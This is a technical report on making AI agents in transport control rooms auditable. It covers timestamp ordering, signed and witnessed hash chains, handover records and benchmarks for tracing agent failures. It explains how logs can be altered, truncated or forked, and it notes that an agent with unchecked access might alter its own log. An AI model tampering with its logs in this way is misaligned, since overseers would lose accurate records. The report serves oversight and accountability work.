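The format is a proposal by a single author, Sharif of CyberSecAI Ltd, who submitted the draft to the IETF as an individual. The IETF has not endorsed it. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires in February 2027. The draft covers only agents that use large language models, which leaves out the speed-limit controllers near Nashville. It also gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duties, although the Digital Omnibus had already postponed them.

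### Putting events in order when clocks disagree

The vehicle-network standard allows message timestamps to deviate by up to one second, without specifying from what. Suppose this means that each clock may be up to one second fast or slow. An event that one system recorded at 07:49:30 then happened between 07:49:29 and 07:49:31, and an event that another system recorded at 07:49:32 happened between 07:49:31 and 07:49:33. Both could have happened at 07:49:31. In general, if each clock may be wrong by up to e, the order of two events is certain only when

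|t₁ − t₂| > 2e

where t₁ and t₂ are the recorded times. With clocks that may be one second off, the recorded times must be more than two seconds apart.

The queued command, C3, ran twelve seconds after the officer's takeover, so the order is certain. If C3 had been logged at 07:49:31, it would still have appeared after the takeover in the log but could have run before it. Sharif's draft requires operators to synchronise clocks over the network and raise an alert when one drifts by more than 100 milliseconds (ms). If every clock stayed within that limit, an investigator could tell the order of events logged more than 200 ms apart.

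When clocks disagree, investigators can use messages to work out the order of events, because a message is always sent before it is received. Suppose the dispatch agent sends a command at 07:44:00.0 by its own clock and the barrier controller records receiving it at 07:43:59.4. The controller's clock must be at least 0.6 seconds behind the agent's. If the controller sends a reply at 07:43:59.5 by its own clock and the agent receives it at 07:44:00.2, the controller's clock is at most 0.7 seconds behind. The investigator can then correct the controller's other times from around that moment to within a tenth of a second.

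This works only for events that messages connect. Two unrelated events can be close together, and the order in which a recorder received them may look like cause and effect. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) therefore numbers every event but also allows a tag for events that ran at the same time.

When an officer takes manual control while a command is already on its way, it is hard to establish which came first, since neither event causes the other. One solution is for the console to notify every device when manual control begins, and for each device to number everything it receives. An investigator could then tell from the device's log whether C3 ran before or after the notice arrived, and so whether the device should have refused the command, even without knowing to the millisecond when the officer pressed the button.

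### Hash chains, signatures and witnesses

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different fingerprint, and for a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula for a chain of records:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ JCS(eᵢ))

Here eᵢ is the i-th event record and hᵢ is its fingerprint. SHA-256 is a common hash function, and JCS is a fixed format for writing records, so identical contents always give identical data. The symbol ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain begins with a fixed value, h₀.

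If somebody edits record 7 of the incident so that the dispatch agent appears to have closed ramp A twice and never touched ramp B, the record no longer matches its fingerprint, h₇. Correcting h₇ would break the match at h₈, and so on to the end of the log. However, the formula contains no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate h₇ and every later fingerprint, leaving a chain that looks intact.

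Digital signatures make a log harder to alter, because only the holder of a secret key can produce them. They protect the log from outsiders and from employees without access to the key, but not from the operator. Nguyen and Husain (2026) point out in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* that whoever holds the logging key could construct a different history that would pass every check.

Neither method reveals that the last entries are missing, because a shortened chain is still valid. Nguyen and Husain deleted entries from the end of their signed log, and their checker did not detect the deletion. Entries can also be lost by accident. In one of Shaw's experiments, a database confirmed that each decision was saved before writing it to disk. Crashes in five runs destroyed the records of seven decisions that had already gone out to the programs waiting for them, and every chain still passed the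 check.

The remedy is to send the latest fingerprint regularly to an independent witness outside the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues do this in batches of 100 events. They combine the fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint remains for the whole batch. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets the operator prove that one record belongs to the batch without showing the other 99. If the system records one event per second, up to 100 seconds of records are unprotected at any time. The operator should keep this interval short, so that the witness has the fingerprint before anyone realises that a record is damaging.

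A witness also stops an operator from keeping two versions of a log, one for the police and one for the insurer. Bindschaedler and colleagues created such forks at ten positions in a 10,000-event log. They detected all ten by comparing the versions with fingerprints held externally, but none by checking each version by itself.

| Problem | Hash chain | Chain signed by the operator | Signed chain with outside witness |
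|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changed an earlier entry | Detected, unless they recalculated the rest | Detected, unless they had the key | Detected, if the witness had the fingerprint by then |
| Someone deleted the last entries | Missed | Missed | Detected up to the last fingerprint sent |
| Two versions of the log exist | Missed | Missed | Detected, if the witness had the fingerprint by then |
| An entry was false when written | Missed | Missed | Missed |
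| Nobody logged the event | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### Records that are false or missing from the start

The problems in the last two rows of the table are probably the more common ones in a control room. If an officer was using a colleague's login at 07:43:50, a hash chain will preserve the wrong name. If a technician opens the cabinet beside ramp B and lowers the barrier by hand, there may be no record to protect. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder cannot show that every event reached it.

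Separate sources can help with this, but better cryptography doesn't fix it. Sharif, like Shah and Kathrotia, recommends that a component other than the agent write the records. The barrier's motor and a nearby camera provide further evidence that depends on neither the agent nor that component. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, in which each party keeps its own part of the log, helps for the same reason.

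For high-risk systems, Sharif's draft requires one record of the authorisation before any action that changes something outside the agent, and a second record of the result. An approval record written only after the barrier has moved cannot show that anything checked the command beforehand.

Shaw tested a strict version of this rule, in which the system that permits or refuses an agent's actions gives no answer until it has saved the decision. Across 70 runs and 155,946 requests, Shaw crashed, froze, disconnected and overloaded parts of the system in 13 ways. Every decision that reached the requesting program had exactly one record. But 287 requests had a record and no answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the program's two-second deadline. A record that the system permitted the barrier to close therefore doesn't prove that the barrier moved, and an investigator still needs feedback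 from the device.

Refusing every command while the logging database is down could leave a ramp open in front of a crash, as with a barrier that has lost its connection. Shaw's system can instead be set to record on a local disk that the action is running without a decision, and then let it proceed. That setting seems right for closing a ramp in an emergency, but an agent that retimes signals to save fuel can wait for the database.

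### Blockchain or a trusted third party

A blockchain is a shared log that many computers hold and extend together, so that no one computer can rewrite it. China's Implementation Opinions encourage research on using blockchain to trace agents, and *AIAuditTrack* proposes a way to do this. In its design, each AI program has an address on the chain and records its exchanges there. Each record includes at least the caller, the recipients and the trace identifier.

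Luo and colleagues report 100% on all six of their measures, including finding the responsible program and reconstructing branching tasks. The result comes from a scripted simulation in which they chose the task patterns and which programs would fail or tamper with records. They compared the advertised capacity of a different blockchain with an estimate of how often people use ChatGPT and DeepSeek, rather than measuring how much traffic their own system could handle. They acknowledge that frequent exchanges may cause bottlenecks and leave trials on real platforms to future work.

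The design also relies on a central authority to issue identities and trace identifiers. If everyone already trusts that authority, it could keep the log itself. The minimum record has no field for the scope of an approval, so an auditor could not use it to determine whether the dispatch agent had followed the rule to stay within its approval, no matter how many computers held a copy.

Bindschaedler and colleagues use a blockchain much more sparingly, storing only one fingerprint per batch. They estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a secondary network, compared with $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. For internal audits, they think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. If two organisations have agreed on an auditor, they suggest that a public log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. They consider a public blockchain useful when the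 parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone to trust.

Most transport operators can agree on a common authority in advance. A road authority, its suppliers and its contractors sign contracts before an agent closes any ramp, and they can name a witness in those contracts, such as a regulator or an accident investigation body. A blockchain shared among several computers also adds equipment and network delay, which *Right to History* (2026) describes as excessive for logging agents on a single machine. The case for blockchain is better where no common authority exists, perhaps between a port, a foreign shipowner and the supplier of the ship's navigation agent.

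For an ordinary control room, a signed log with a second copy at a third party is the better choice. Sharif's draft recommends a similar arrangement, with one copy for everyday searches and an uneditable copy under different management. The third party should hold the records themselves, encrypted if necessary, because a fingerprint on a blockchain can show that a surviving record is genuine but cannot restore one the operator has lost.

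The third party could collude with the operator or lose its copy. To guard against this, the operator can send fingerprints to two parties with different interests, such as the regulator and the insurer.

### Delay and the state of existing software

Checking and recording each action takes time. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that sits between a language-model agent and its tools. Aegis examines each action before it happens, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and keeps signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 consecutive actions, the median delay was 8.3 ms, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 ms. In separate tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers prepared. It also blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless actions.

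The vehicle-network standard allows 100 ms end to end in an emergency. A delay of 23.1 ms would use nearly a quarter of that, and four such checks in a row would use 92.4 ms, leaving almost no time to detect the obstacle and apply the brakes. However, the researchers tested Aegis on actions such as database queries and file reads, not on vehicles or roadside units. They also don't report the longest delay, which matters more for braking than the median.

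Calculating the fingerprints takes very little of this time. Nguyen and Husain measured an average of about 0.024 ms to add an entry to a signed chain, and Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 0.048 ms per event, both on a single computer. Waiting for other systems takes longer. Sharif estimates that getting a timestamp from an outside authority takes 50 to 200 ms, which could exceed the whole emergency allowance.

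Saving each record to disk before answering also limits how quickly one chain can record events. On one laptop, Shaw's system sustained a median of 58.5 decisions per second on a single chain while keeping 99% of the answers within half a second. Six vehicles that each logged ten decisions a second would exceed that. Four separate chains together handled about 3.1 times as many decisions, but the investigator then has four logs to join.

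An agent that brakes a vehicle should act under a standing grant, write its record locally, and send that record to the outside witness afterwards. There is time for the full check before a ramp closure, since the officer in the invented incident took 45 seconds to approve one.

Much agent software may not be ready for these measures. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from a language model without checking it. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes the scanner, which analyses a program's code before deployment and doesn't observe the program running.

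The scan is only a proxy for auditability, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge. It is relevant because an agent with unchecked access to its computer might be able to change its own log. But the number of security faults in a project does not determine how good its records are. The six projects were also built for research and programming, so the count of 617 is weak evidence about software that an operator would buy for a port or a metro line.

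### Privacy and the order of events

A log precise enough for an investigator can also reveal where a driver goes every morning. The Jiangsu Internet Association's vehicle-network standard therefore requires agents to blur locations and, except in emergencies, reduce timestamps to the minute before uploading vehicle data.

If an operator blurred the incident's records in the same way, the takeover at 07:49:30 and the execution of C3 at 07:49:42 would both be recorded as 07:49. Nobody could then tell from the times whether the command ran before or after the officer took control, or whether it broke the rule against agent commands during manual control.

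The exception for emergencies is of limited use to investigators, because an agent can apply it only after it detects an emergency, and they usually want to know what happened in the minutes before that. In the invented incident, the vehicles would have treated data from before 07:42:10 as routine and already blurred it.

Operators can protect drivers' privacy and still preserve the order of events. The simplest way is to keep the exact times but restrict who may see them, for instance by requiring two people to approve each access and recording who looked. This protects against curious staff, but not against a thief who copies the database or a later manager who relaxes the rule.

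A stronger method is to keep the exact records encrypted and put only blurred times in the everyday log. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, each event has its own key, so an operator can decrypt three records out of a thousand for an auditor and keep the rest encrypted. The weak point is the master key for each batch, because a court that obtained it could decrypt everything in the batch.

Sensitive data can be recovered from its fingerprint if there are few enough possible values to try them all. Sharif's draft keeps a fingerprint of each command's details and leaves the details to a separate store. With only twelve ramps, anyone could calculate the fingerprint of each possible command and see which one matched. The same method works on number plates, and on an exact time when the log already gives the minute. Adding a secret random value to each record before calculating the fingerprint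 prevents this.

Privacy law may also require an operator to delete a record from the middle of a chain. The draft replaces the record with a marker that keeps the old fingerprint and gives the date and reason for the deletion, so the rest of the chain still passes verification. A dishonest operator could use this to remove record 7 and cite privacy as the reason. Deletions should therefore require the third party's agreement and stop as soon as anyone reports an incident.

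Event-triggered retention avoids storing most of the exact data for long. A vehicle or roadside unit continuously overwrites its detailed records and saves the last few minutes when something happens, such as hard braking, a takeover or a serious alert. This works well for crashes, which are obvious at once. It works less well for the late ambulance, because the hospital might not complain until the next day, and nothing at the time would have triggered a roadside unit to save its data. The detailed records should last at least as long as complaints usually take to arrive, which for a road operator probably means weeks.

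## How changes of control are recorded, and how people take over

In the records of the invented incident, the officer's takeover is a single line: at 07:49:30 the duty officer took manual control, and the system confirmed it. Accurate clocks and signatures would preserve that line perfectly, but it leaves out most of what an investigator needs to know about the change of control. When an agent asks a person to take over, there are five moments to record, and they may be seconds or minutes apart:

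- Request issued: the agent asks the person to take control.
- Request noticed: the person becomes aware of the request.
- Control accepted: the person presses a button, grips a steering wheel or states aloud that they are taking over.
- Agent released: the agent's commands stop having any effect.
- First effective human command: something changes on the road, track or water because of what the person did.

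Delays at different points in a handover suggest different problems. If the person took a long time to notice the alarm, it may have been too quiet, or nobody may have been at the console. A long delay between noticing the alarm and accepting control suggests that the person was still trying to understand the situation. If the agent kept control after the person had accepted it, the cause is probably in the equipment.

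The moment when an officer notices a takeover request is the hardest to record because it happens in the officer's head. A click on "acknowledge" shows that the officer had noticed the request by then, but not exactly when. A camera that tracks the officer's gaze can narrow down the time, though people sometimes look at a warning without taking it in.

### Why "manual mode on" is not enough

The duty officer took over without a request, so the incident has only three of the five moments.

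| Moment | In the invented incident |
|---|---|
| Request issued | None |
| Request noticed | None |
| Control accepted | 07:49:30 |
| Agent released | No earlier than 07:49:42, when the queued command C3 ran |
| First effective human command | 08:06:00, when the officer reopened the ramps |

The system's confirmation at 07:49:30 can only have meant that the console had changed mode, because C3 still ran afterwards. Someone who saw only the "manual mode on" entry would probably attribute the diversion to the officer, who was by then the last person in control.

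The table also shows that the officer's first recorded command after the takeover came 16 minutes and 30 seconds later. Until then, the only new command to affect the traffic was the agent's. The officer may have seen no need to act, given orders by radio, or sent commands that a device rejected. An investigator would need the rejected commands and the radio recordings to tell which of these happened.

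The handover record should also list every command that was still waiting to run when the officer took over, whether the console displayed it, and what happened to it. If the officer let a displayed command run, that was a decision, but the officer had no chance to stop a command that the console didn't display.

Handing control back needs the same care. Record 10 of the incident covers both the reopening of the ramps and the return of control in a single line. By then, the agent's information about the road may be 16 minutes old, and the agent may still have a plan to close ramp A. The record should therefore show when the officer offered control, when the agent confirmed that it had loaded the current state of the barriers, and when it began to issue commands again.

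### What UN Regulation 157 requires

Cars have some of the most detailed rules on recording a takeover. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. A driver must remain available to take over. The details below are from the version with Amendment 4, published by UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe.

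When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the system starts bringing the car to a stop, but it must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the demand unless there is a severe failure.

Each car must have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), and the driver cannot activate the lane-keeping system unless this recorder works. The recorder stores an entry whenever the lane-keeping system is switched on or off, demands a takeover, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, begins to stop the car on its own, has a severe failure or detects a collision. Each entry contains the event, the reason for it where the regulation lists one, the date, and the time to the nearest second, accurate to within one second. The software version that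 was running must also be identifiable. If several events share a timestamp, the record must show their order.

| Moment | Entry under Regulation 157 |
|---|---|
| Request issued | Transition demand, with one of eight reasons |
| Request noticed | None |
| Control accepted | Deactivation, with one of four reasons |
| System released | The same deactivation entry |
| First effective human command | Only if that command deactivated the system |

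The driver's acceptance of control and the system's release of it share a log entry, but they don't always happen at the same time. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay deactivation until the danger of a collision has passed. It may also weaken or ignore the driver's input if that input would cause an imminent collision. The recorder must log this suppression, and the record can support a driver who later says, correctly, that the car did not respond to the wheel.

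Control can also be divided between the driver and the system for a few seconds. If a driver who isn't holding the wheel brakes harder than the system, the driver's braking overrides the system's, but the system keeps steering and issues a transition demand.

The car has to check more about the driver than it has to record. It can treat a driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. During a demand to take over, the driver can take control by grasping the wheel, as long as the system confirms that they are attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze. The recorder must log that the driver was unavailable if this triggered a demand, but it does not have to log a finding that the driver was attentive. Grasping the wheel also has no separate entry among the four recorded reasons for deactivation.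 An investigator may therefore be able to tell that the driver took over but not why the system classed the driver as ready.

The regulation sets no fixed retention period. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries. According to a footnote, UNECE's working group on automated vehicles is considering a capacity of 2,500 timestamps to cover six months of use, or about 14 entries a day. A commuter who switches the system on and off twice a day would make four entries, plus any for transition demands. A delivery van that made 50 entries a day would fill the memory in 50 days.

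### How these recorders differ from crash recorders

Many cars already have an event data recorder, which people often compare to an aircraft's black box. Under UN rules (reproduced on EUR-Lex), this recorder continuously updates data in temporary memory. *A Model for the Design of Automated Vehicle Event Data Recorders (2025)* says these devices store data from several seconds before, during and after a crash, and argues that current designs do not meet the needs of automated driving.

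A crash recorder provides good evidence of how the car moved, including its speed and braking, while a DSSAD is meant to show who was driving. In *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, a 2021 presentation, Doherty, who co-chaired the UN group on both recorders, said the DSSAD's purpose was to establish the cause of a crash and identify the status of the system and of the driver. TRL, a British transport research organisation, expects handover records to help determine who had operational responsibility at the time of an incident.

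The difference matters most when there is no crash, as with the late ambulance. A crash recorder would probably have saved no data, but a DSSAD-type recorder would still have logged every change of control.

Crash investigators need both the DSSAD entries and the crash recorder's data, so Regulation 157 requires that they can retrieve the crash data together with the DSSAD entries from at least the last 30 seconds before the recorder's trigger. If privacy law forbids including the date and time, each entry instead shows how long before the trigger the event occurred. This neatly solves the privacy problem with blurred timestamps, because it hides when the journey took place but keeps the order of events.

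The division between crash recorders and data storage systems for automated driving (DSSAD) is still unsettled for vehicles that drive themselves. In February 2026 the UN group postponed a decision on crash recorders for these vehicles until it had analysed the overlap with DSSAD rules, according to *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (2026)* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

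### China's vehicle recorders

China has a mandatory national standard for the same purpose. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB 44497-2024* (2024) has applied to new vehicle models seeking approval since 1 January 2026. It divides recorders into two types. A Type I recorder stores timestamped events, impacts, and moments when the automated system requests braking harder than 5 m/s². Regulation 157 also treats braking above this threshold as an emergency manoeuvre. A Type II recorder stores the same data and also records continuously while the automated system is active. Passenger cars and light vans may have either type, but buses and heavier lorries must have Type II.

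Continuous recording is more useful than a record of separate events for studying a takeover. Separate events show an investigator that the driver took control at 14:05:12, but continuous data can also show whether the car was already drifting out of its lane. The data must be in memory that survives a loss of power, and the standard provides for a locked state in which the recorder cannot overwrite the data.

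Some cities go further for test vehicles. Shenzhen's draft rules require a test vehicle to save data from at least the 90 seconds before an accident or failure and keep it for at least a year. The data includes the control mode, any remote commands the vehicle received, and video and sound from inside the vehicle that show the driver's interaction with the system. Xiamen's 2026 draft lists almost the same data and adds a minimum transmission rate of once per second.

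The interior video could fill the gap in Regulation 157, because it may show the driver looking up from a phone when the alarm sounds. For tests with nobody in the driver's seat, Shenzhen's draft also requires the vehicle to distinguish between commands sent from the driver's seat, another seat and a remote seat. A control room with several consoles needs an equivalent field, since "manual command" alone doesn't identify which console sent it.

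### The new UN regulation on automated driving

UN Regulation 185 will cover systems that handle the whole driving task in cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News (2026) reported its adoption in June and expected it to enter into force in about a month. However, the United Nations (2026) issued a treaty notice on 30 July that gives countries six months to object, so the earliest realistic date is late January 2027. The regulation will not become binding if more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

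The regulation will require a DSSAD too. *GlobalAutoRegs' DSSAD guidance document* describes records of when a feature is switched on or off, when the vehicle leaves the conditions the feature is designed for, and how it falls back to a safer state. The system also saves a continuous series of measurements when there is a collision or similar trigger. An April 2026 proposal, *GlobalAutoRegs' ADS (2026)*, would require images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it.

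Drivers may be able to see part of the record. Draft provisions in *GlobalAutoRegs' ADS guidance and interpretation document* require the vehicle's display to make activation and deactivation data available, but limit who can see the times. A driver who disputes having been in control could then check the data at the roadside.

GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises proposals from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, to change how the regulation treats handovers. According to one proposal, the text does not clearly define when a handover requested by the system begins. The proposal would exclude advance notice from the handover. Suppose a car displays "prepare to drive" at 14:00:00 and formally requests a takeover at 14:00:20, and the driver responds at 14:00:25. The driver took either five seconds or 25, depending on whether the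 advance notice counts, and a court could well judge the driver differently in each case.

Another proposal would have the car reduce its control gradually as the driver takes over, and increase it again if the vehicle's response becomes unsafe. This is sensible because a sudden release in a bend could be dangerous. But the release would then take time and could be reversed, so a recorder would have to log when it starts, when it ends and any moment when the car takes control back. A related proposal would end the handover if the driver is still not suitably engaged when the time runs out, and tell the driver why.

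### Handovers in air traffic control and on railways

Air traffic controllers' handover procedures separate several of the moments that a "manual mode on" entry combines. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's Order JO 7110.65, the incoming controller looks at the traffic, gets a spoken briefing, and then states that they have assumed responsibility. The outgoing controller releases the position, notes the time, and stays to check for omissions before signing off.

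The new controller is briefed before accepting responsibility. Unlike the button in the invented control room, this sequence gives an investigator some evidence that the controller understood the traffic when they took over.

European control centres also pass flights to each other electronically. Eurocontrol's OLDI standard for these exchanges has separate messages for proposing a handover, accepting it, telling the other centre that the pilot has been instructed to change frequency, and confirming that the new controller is in contact with the aircraft. A transport operator could adapt these four messages, with few changes, for handovers between an agent and an officer.

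Railways tend to rely on equipment that prevents two people from controlling the same thing at the same time. On a British railway, somebody beside the track may need to work a set of points from a local panel, called a ground frame. The signaller has to release the frame first, and until the signaller gets it back, the interlocking prevents signals from sending a train into the area. If the invented operator's signs and barriers had worked like this, C3 could not have run after the takeover.

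Trains that use the European Train Control System ask the driver to acknowledge certain changes of mode, such as a switch to driving on sight. If the driver doesn't acknowledge within about five seconds, the train brakes. A legal recorder on board stores the acknowledgement. This record proves that the driver pressed the button, but drivers who press it many times a shift may do so out of habit.

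### Ships and remote operators

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted rules for autonomous ships in May 2026. The U.S. Coast Guard (2026) describes them as a non-mandatory code, in effect since 1 July 2026, for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. Infomarine, a shipping news service, reports that IMO expects a mandatory version to enter into force on 1 January 2032.

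IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) requires every ship to have a human master, who may be on board or in a remote operations centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may be responsible during one voyage, but only one at a time. When command passes to a remote centre, within one, or between two, the new master must have enough time and information to understand the situation before taking responsibility.

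The master's responsibility doesn't depend on whether software is steering. A ship may therefore switch from autonomous to remote operation under the same master, or change masters while the software continues to steer. An investigator needs separate records of these two kinds of change.

The code leaves others to decide which fields to log, but the data must be detailed enough to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including remote operation and automated decisions. The section on data logging does not list a transfer of command as a separate entry, though a record could hardly be complete without one. Operators must keep the data for at least 30 days. A container ship can take longer than that to sail from Shanghai to Rotterdam, so the log of a handover in the first week could be deleted before the ship arrives. The code also applies the existing rules on voyage data recorders,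 the ship's equivalent of a black box.

With road vehicles, a remote person often isn't in control. EU rules quoted by France's transport directorate, DGITM (2024), say that a remote intervention operator may not drive a fully automated vehicle and that the automated system must keep driving. French rules also separate the operator who intervenes from a supervisor who checks that the operator follows the procedures (DGITM, 2024).

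A British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs sorts remote support into four kinds: switching a feature off, watching a fleet, giving the vehicle information and driving it. Only remote driving is a full takeover. If a log records all four as "remote intervention", a reader could mistake someone who only told a car that a lane was clear for someone who drove it into a barrier.

### How quickly people take over

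Most takeover experiments put drivers in simulators and measure the time from the request to the driver's first action. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies. The mean time was about 2.7 seconds, but means for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. People were faster when the situation was urgent, when the request included a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing a task that took their eyes off the road.

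The average partly reflects which situations researchers chose to test. Many experiments left drivers only a few seconds before a collision, so slow responses were hardly possible. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton removed this time pressure in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). Their 26 drivers resumed control in a simulator whenever they felt ready, taking between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was 4.6 seconds when drivers had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading.

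Operators should plan for the slow end of this range. A system that gives everyone the median time will fail half of them.

There is less evidence on control rooms, where one person supervises many vehicles and has no steering wheel. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman gave experienced air traffic controllers a tool that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The tool improved their performance when it was reliable, but when it was imperfect, controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. Similarly, an officer who usually relies on a monitoring agent may be slower to notice problems the agent has missed, and a takeover is most likely to matter in those cases.

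### What reaction time shows about readiness

A short reaction time shows that a person perceived the request to take over and could move, but not that they understood the situation. Tobias Vogelpohl and colleagues measured the difference with 60 drivers in *Transitioning to manual driving requires additional time after automation deactivation* (2018). About 90% of heavily distracted drivers had switched off the automation within seven to eight seconds, but it took 12 to 15 seconds for the same share to look at the mirror and the speed display.

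By this measure, the ten seconds in Regulation 157 is enough for most drivers to take control, but not for all of them to know what is behind them. The comparison is rough, because a driver can look in the mirror without learning anything and the regulation lets the car wait longer than ten seconds. Still, if a driver took over after eight seconds and hit another car while changing lanes two seconds later, an investigator should not assume that the driver had been ready.

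The duty officer's task is harder than the driver's. A driver can see most of the relevant facts through the windscreen, but the officer needs to know which ramps are closed, which commands are waiting and where the ambulance is. An officer could respond to an alarm within a second without knowing any of this. A better test than response time is how long the officer takes to give the first correct command, or whether the officer can answer questions about these facts when a simulated incident is paused.

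Even this wouldn't settle when the officer becomes responsible, because that depends on the rules rather than on how quickly the officer reacts. Under the maritime code, a new master should understand the situation before assuming responsibility. In a car, control can pass to an attentive driver as soon as they grasp the wheel. A control room could follow the maritime approach for planned handovers, but in an emergency the officer may have to take control before they understand everything. The record should then show what information the officer had at the time.

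### Simulators and real use

People in a simulator know that nobody will get hurt, and they usually expect something to happen. A driver on an ordinary commute may go for months without an urgent request to take over. In experiments, people respond faster after they have done one takeover, which suggests that repeated trials make drivers look more prepared than they would be on the road.

Drivers don't always respond more slowly on real roads, though. In *Transition to manual* (2017), Eriksson, Victoria Banks and Stanton compared the simulator drivers with 12 people who drove a Tesla on a public motorway. The motorway drivers generally took over faster, and the times in the two settings were strongly correlated. Simulators may therefore be better for comparing two alarm designs than for predicting how many seconds a person will need. The motorway takeovers were not urgent, and drivers had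 to supervise the Tesla throughout, so the result may not apply to somebody who has been watching a film.

Records from everyday use could eventually provide far more data than experiments, but they have their own bias because drivers often choose to take over at easy moments, and these cases could hide the few urgent ones. The reasons recorded in a DSSAD help to separate them, for example by distinguishing a deactivation after a demand triggered by a system failure from one on a quiet exit ramp. But unless the records show when the driver noticed the demand, investigators can't tell whether a slow response was due to a late alarm, an unnoticed alarm or a driver who needed time to think.

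A control room can collect better evidence by recording all five moments in drills as well as in real incidents. Some drills should leave a command waiting when the officer takes over, as C3 was, to test whether the officer finds it before it runs.

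## Experiments on tracing failures to an agent and a step

Even with complete logs, matching clocks and unaltered records, somebody still has to work out which agent caused a failure and at which step. Since 2025 researchers have measured how well people and AI models can do this. Most of their experiments use language-model agents that search the web, serve customers or write code.

### The Who&When benchmark

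*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later work starts from. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together to answer practical questions. The task is to identify the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step.

A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success:

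Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0

τ is the original run, and τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ is the same run with that mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts.

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they discussed these cases until they agreed. The labels are therefore careful opinions about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) points out that annotators cannot check in practice whether a label meets the definition, because they have no guaranteed correct action to substitute and cannot regenerate the rest of the run.

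Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of using a language model, GPT-4o, to find the agent and the step. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table averages the results over two types of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
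|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

A model can identify the agent more easily when it reads the whole log, because it can compare what all the agents did. Close reading helps it find the step, but even the best method was only slightly better than guessing. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, and for logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to 0% accuracy in identifying the exact step.

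The models were more useful for narrowing the search. In tests on one hand-built system, having a model read the whole log gave an answer within five steps of the correct one 43.1% of the time. All three methods also correctly identified which of that system's agents made the most decisive errors overall. An operator could use such a result to decide which agent to repair first, but it would be weak evidence about a particular accident.

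### How far results had moved by late 2026

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model specifically to trace failures, and it outperformed much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18.18%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a further improvement in finding the step, but step accuracy is still markedly lower than agent accuracy across all the methods it compares.

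Newer benchmarks avoid some of the guesswork in labelling by planting the errors. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run. The benchmark keeps only the runs where the error changed the outcome. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested three general models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, on 311 of these runs, all from an agent that plays a text game. The models named the correct step 56% to 59% of the time.

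That is about four times the best figure in the table, but much of the difference may come from the test. Xu and Gao also built a simple classifier that scored each step using only that step's words, and it found the planted error in all 311 runs. The planted errors had recognisable wording, and in 310 of the runs the agent's written reasoning also stopped immediately after the error.

Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. The general models' scores fell by no more than nine points. An operator who bought a tracing tool because of its benchmark score could therefore get one that had learned to recognise how the benchmark was made.

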